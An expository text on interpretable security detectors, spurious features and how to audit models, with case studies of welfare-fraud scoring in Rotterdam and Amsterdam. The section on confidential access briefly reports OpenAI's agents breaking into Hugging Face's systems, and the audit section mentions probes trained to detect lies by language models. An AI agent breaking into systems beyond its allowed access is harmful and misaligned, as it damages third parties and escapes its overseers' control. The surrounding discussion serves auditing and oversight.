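Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one will do. Her article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* points out that a separate explanation cannot match the model in every case, because it would then be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the user does not know which 10% it gets wrong. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, many models often perform about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

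The VPN audit supports the first argument, because a surrogate tree matched the network on every test case but did not show what the network relied on. But a model that people can read may also use spurious features. Arp and colleagues' linear Android detector learned to treat play.google.com as a sign of a harmless app. Its readable weights made this easier to discover but did not prevent it.

### XSEC

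*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) introduced XSEC, a network that produces its explanation as part of the decision. It learns ten prototypes for each class, each with a mask that selects a few features. For a new input, it applies each mask, converts the selected features into a list of numbers and measures how close this list is to the prototype. XSEC chooses the class from these similarities alone. To explain its decision, it adds up the masks of the best matches, weighted by similarity. If the two best matches have similarities of 3 and 1, and the first uses packet count and time-to-live while the second uses time-to-live and a TCP flag, then time-to-live gets a score of 4, packet count 3 and the flag 1.

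The table compares XSEC with the most accurate of the ordinary networks that Shreekumar and colleagues tested.

| Task | XSEC | Best opaque network | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 10.5 and 1.5 |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 61.5 and 35.5 |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.45% | 8.5 and 5.5 |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.53% | 52.1 and 34.7 |
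| Network attack types | 99.92% | 99.96% | 0.8 and 0.4 |

Shreekumar and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, and it is small in percentage points, but XSEC made seven times as many errors on PDF files. XSEC's explanations are identical in every run, unlike those of LIME and SHAP. They are still less complete than Rudin's argument requires, because an ordinary neural network compares the selected features with prototypes that people cannot interpret. An analyst can see which features affected the verdict but not which values would have changed it.

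The explanations also drew attention to a questionable feature, the minimum time-to-live. In the intrusion data, its value is 31 for most benign flows and often higher, such as 254, for attacks. XSEC ranked it among the top three features for both correctly classified example flows, and in one of its errors it flagged a benign flow with a value of 254. Shreekumar and colleagues note that the pattern is specific to this dataset and reflects the network path and the computer's configuration, but they count the high ranking as a success because the feature separates the classes. An auditor who knew about nPrintML's spurious reliance on time-to-live would probably read the same explanation as a reason to retrain the detector without that feature.

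### Traffic-CBM

Jin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic-CBM*, applied a similar idea to encrypted traffic. Their model condenses each connection into 18 numbers, which they call concepts. Six summarise flow statistics, four describe the sequence of packets, five represent the bytes of the first five packets and three compare bytes across those packets. The final score for each class is a sum in which each term depends on at most two concepts:

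$$s = b + \sum_{p} u_p(c_p) + \sum_{p<q} v_{pq}(c_p, c_q)$$

Here b is a constant, c_p is the value of concept p, and the model learns the functions u and v in training. An analyst can therefore plot every term and see how much each concept, or pair of concepts, contributes. The table compares macro-F1 on the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Traffic-CBM | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| CipherSpectrum, one encryption method | 96.0% | 98.0% (FS-Net) |
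| CipherSpectrum, mixed | 93.3% | 97.2% (FS-Net) |
| CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 72.2% | 89.3% (NetMamba) |
| ISCX VPN, applications | 72.0% | 78.8% (NetMamba) |
| ISCX VPN, services | 88.4% | 93.2% (YaTC) |
| USTC-TFC | 99.11% | 99.10% (YaTC) |

Traffic-CBM came first on only one of the six benchmarks, by 0.01 points, but no rival did well on all of them. It averaged 87%, and the next best model averaged 74%. Most rivals use only one kind of input, such as raw bytes, so this advantage may come more from combining inputs than from interpretability. When Jin and colleagues replaced the readable sum with an ordinary network, the score on CSTNET rose from 72.2% to 76.6%, so the sum accounts for about a quarter of the gap to NetMamba there.

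The concepts do affect the result. On the first CipherSpectrum benchmark, removing the five most important ones cut accuracy from 96.0% to 13.4%, while removing the five least important cut it only to 95.5%. But a reader can't tell from a concept's name what the evidence is, only where it comes from. One of the most influential concepts is "packet 4", and the network that condenses this packet's bytes into one number is as opaque as any other.

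Spurious features may remain among the bytes that Traffic-CBM reads. Jin and colleagues removed addresses, ports and, on CipherSpectrum, website names before training. But the model reads 64 bytes of each packet from position 38 onward, which is where the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers begin in a packet with standard Ethernet and IP headers. NetMamba's result on Surfshark VPN suggests that such counters can matter even when the data are split by connection. If Traffic-CBM relied on them, its explanation would still identify only "packet 4". To detect this, an analyst would have to alter the counters and see whether the score changes, as with an opaque model.

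## What an audit needs

An auditor can test Traffic-CBM by altering the packet counters, without knowing the model's parameters. To find out why the counters predict the label, the auditor would also need the training data and an account of how the researchers split it. How much an audit can establish about a spurious feature therefore depends on what the developer provides.

### Levels of access

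*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access allows only queries. White-box access includes the parameters, the internal activations and the ability to retrain the model, and grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box access" covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of internal tests, so an auditor who has every parameter may still lack information about the data.

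The malware detector whose score is 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1ab, where b stands for a third-party store, shows what each kind of access contributes to an audit.

| The auditor has | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Changing the store raises the score by 0.3 or 0.4 | Whether a feature that nobody varied also matters |
| Parameters | The whole formula | Whether third-party stores really carry more malware |
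| Training data, labelling rules and code | The developers collected all their malware from third-party stores | How much weight the trained detector gives to the store |

An auditor learns less from a deep network's parameters than from those of a model whose formula people can read. But access to the network's parameters still lets the auditor use integrated gradients and LRP, which beat the query-based methods in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison.

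Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to test. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give more weight to queries, which they regard as the minimum for any audit. The same training data can produce many different models, so an artefact in the data only hints at what the audited system does, while a query's output certainly comes from that system. Roy and Minu's intrusion data support this point, since the attackers' addresses revealed the attacks but LightGBM hardly needed them. Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about how the developers worked. The two positions are compatible for spurious features, because auditors can use the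 data to find candidate features and then use queries to test whether the model relies on them.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps an audit by training networks to act as auditors. In one task, the auditor estimated how much a small classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough. In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor given only the verdicts did no better than chance at detecting this (an AUC of about 0.50). Adding the scores and all hidden layers raised the average AUC to about 0.69.

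Whether a detector responds to a known feature is also a question about its average outputs, so an auditor should be able to answer it with queries alone if the developer replies honestly. This is only an analogy, because Goyal and colleagues did not study spurious features, and these classifiers had only five inputs.

An auditor's own tools can also learn shortcuts. In a third task, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by language models. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on other kinds.

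### Explaining a copy of the model

An auditor who cannot get a classifier's parameters can train a copy on its predictions and explain the copy instead. Warnecke and colleagues tested this on their Android and PDF detectors. They trained three copies of each, with one, two and three hidden layers, then applied LRP and compared the ten most relevant features with those of the original. The overlap was about 0.7 for the Android detector and 0.55 for the PDF detector.

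Warnecke and colleagues consider explaining a trained copy of a classifier a good alternative to black-box explanation methods, but the copy's explanation can miss a shortcut that the original uses. On average, three of the top ten features for an Android app, and four or five for a PDF document, differed from the original's. The Android copies also agreed more with one another (about 0.85) than with the original, so a second copy that agrees with the first does not confirm the first one's explanation. The method also assumes unlimited queries.

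### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year, the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. The model was a gradient boosting machine, an ensemble of 500 decision trees, and used 315 features. It was not a deep network.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine WIRED audited Rotterdam's model. Lighthouse had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam provided enough material to include the source code, a list of features with their importance, internal evaluations and eventually the model. The city refused to release the training data and sent histograms instead, but the file that displayed them also contained the individual records, without names or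 postcodes. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming. The journalists never received the labels, which record who had broken the rules.

To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, with everyone set to female in one and to male in the other. They then compared how many people the model would flag:

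$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P\big(f(x \text{ with } g = 1) \ge t\big)}{P\big(f(x \text{ with } g = 0) \ge t\big)}$$

Here g is the feature they changed and t is the score that separates the top 10% of the training data from the rest. The ratio for gender was 1.25, so being a woman made someone 25% more likely to be flagged. The ratio for poor Dutch compared with good Dutch was about 2.2. The city's own evaluation found that age had the largest influence. In the journalists' test, changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with higher scores for younger people.

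The journalists also compared groups in the unaltered data, which can give a different result. Parents were over-represented among the people flagged by a factor of 1.7, but the factor was only 1.09 when the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child. Most of the difference therefore probably came from other features associated with parenthood. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that such changes can create implausible people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. Attribution methods that query a detector with impossible traffic have the same weakness.

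The model did not predict violations well. Random checks had found some violation in about 21% of cases, and the city's evaluation rated the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this means its investigations found violations 50% more often, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people would be investigated without any violation being found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom the journalists consulted, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the model did find 50% more violations, but wrongly selecting someone could be serious, because some investigations included searches of people's homes.

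Anyone who could query the model with realistic records could have discovered that it penalised poor Dutch, since the journalists' main test did not use the model's internals. Other findings in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which reproduces the WIRED story, required the data, documentation or answers from the city:

- Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27, although a representative sample would have included about 880. The model had therefore learned its severe treatment of young people from very few cases.
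- The data recorded any caseworker's comment as 1 and an empty field as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.
- About half the people had the language code 0, and the city did not know what it meant.
- The training cases came from random checks, anonymous tips and checks of whole categories, such as all men in one postcode. A group could look risky because of how the city had selected its members.
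- The label "fraud" also covered honest mistakes.

Without the labels, the journalists could not test whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. They showed which features drove the scores and that some could stand in for ethnicity, but not that the features were spurious. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what the model is meant to detect. People who read Dutch poorly may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms, so a language feature could help find errors without helping to detect deliberate fraud. Rotterdam later concluded that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

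### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. It used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each feature. None of the model's 15 features recorded an applicant's gender or ethnic background.

Lighthouse Reports reported in 2025 that, in a trial without consequences for applicants, people without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals. The city then rebalanced the training data by giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications did not. This removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western nationals.

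From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was not much better than caseworkers at choosing them, and the city shelved it that November. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias had reversed. The model was readable and the correction had worked on old data, but neither fact showed how the system would behave on new applications.

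The verdict on such a model also depends on which errors an auditor counts. These are the figures for the original version.

| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blameless applicants whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged foreigners by the first measure and Dutch nationals by the second. If the true rates differ between groups, a correction that improves one measure will usually worsen another. An auditor therefore needs to know the outcomes for each group, and should choose the measure before seeing the results.

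### An audit in order

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as evaluating whether evidence supports a stated claim. For an intrusion detector, the claim might be that it recognises an attack regardless of which machine launches it. The table lists audit steps in order, based on the tests that exposed shortcuts in malware, traffic and payment data.

| Step | What the auditor must be given | What remains open if the step finds no problem |
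|---|---|---|
| 1. State the behaviour to be detected | The detector's purpose and the definition of each label | Whether the detector serves that purpose |
| 2. Trace how the data and labels arose | Raw data, sources, dates, labelling rules and processing code | Artefacts that nobody recorded or noticed |
| 3. Run a trivial baseline | Labelled training and test data | Shortcuts too complicated for the baseline |
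| 4. Split the data by group and by time | Identifiers for senders, machines or stores, dates, and the means to retrain the detector | Traits that different groups share, such as a hosting company |
| 5. Explain individual decisions | Parameters or many queries, and the meaning of every feature | Shortcuts that are absent from the chosen inputs or spread over many features |
| 6. Change the suspected feature | Queries and realistic inputs, and ideally the means to retrain | Rare effects, and other features that carry the same information |
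| 7. Test on fresh data from another source | New data with independent labels | Artefacts that both sources share |

The auditor learns from the early steps what to look for in the later ones. This matters because explanations often fail to reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect, as Adebayo and colleagues found.

The sender lookup and held-out senders in Uddin's study of laundering detectors are good models for steps 3 and 4. Before relying on the rebuilt RevClassify network, Uddin planted a sender signal in a small artificial dataset. The network learned the signal, and a version without sender information did not. A check like this makes a negative result more informative, because it shows the test can find a shortcut when there is one. Step 2 remained incomplete because Elliptic keeps the organisations' labels secret, so Uddin had to rely on the published description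 of the labelling rule.

In step 6, the number of tests limits what a negative result means. If a feature affects the verdict on 1% of inputs, the probability that 300 randomly chosen inputs all miss the effect is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

An auditor who finds nothing in 300 tries can therefore be fairly confident that the feature matters for less than about 1% of similar inputs. This may not be enough if an attacker can choose the input.

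Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If the audit presumes that a detector is sound, an auditor with poor access will rarely gather enough evidence to prove otherwise, which favours the developer. Presuming that the detector is unsound would give the developer a reason to supply the data.

Auditors often have to start in the middle of the table. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an outside regulator investigating an incident typically has only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced AI systems still decide what access outsiders get. An auditor who can only query the model can carry out steps 6 and 7 and a weaker version of step 5, but has to guess which features to suspect.

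### Trade secrets, personal data and help for attackers

Companies resist audits partly because their parameters and training methods are valuable. Allowing queries also puts these at risk, because a competitor could use the same copying technique as an auditor. Training data may contain payments, medical details or other personal information. Criminals can learn how to evade a detector from a report that names its shortcut, although Uddin judged this risk low for Elliptic2 because its labelling rule was already public.

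Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit these risks:

- The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets auditors run their analyses there, without copying the parameters. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model and mock data.
- Auditors work at the company's premises, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

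Amsterdam used a version of the first arrangement. It ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned only totals for each group, which protected the applicants' data. But the journalists had to trust the figures, and the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. An independent auditor working on site could have checked the records directly.

Confidential access can also be too narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Another problem is that insiders may be able to alter logs. Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, proposes recording fraud scores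 and explanations on a blockchain so that changes can be detected.

For a payment or malware detector, a reasonable compromise would be for the developer to give a regulator or independent auditor the data, labelling rules and model in confidence. The public report could immediately state the access, the tests and the overall result, but name the shortcut only after the developer has removed it.

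### What the law requires

Few laws come close to requiring this. Cen and Alur listed seven laws and proposals as of October 2024. New York City's rule for hiring software required a yearly independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and ethnicity. A tool could pass that audit while relying on a spurious feature that affects all groups equally. The EU's Digital Services Act required yearly independent audits, but only of very large online platforms and search engines. California's privacy law required some businesses to assess risks, but not to reveal trade secrets in doing so.

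In finance, the rules described earlier cover only parts of the procedure. From December 2027, the AI Act will require training data to be examined for biases, which covers part of step 2, for credit models but not fraud detectors. The US guidance on validating bank models is not enforceable. The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets applies to one person's case, not to a search for shortcuts across a whole model.

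None of these rules specifically calls for a trivial baseline, a split by group or a test on data from another source. Most also concern decisions about people, so they largely do not cover malware and intrusion detectors. A company that buys such a detector would have to negotiate access in its contract or test the product on its own traffic and files.
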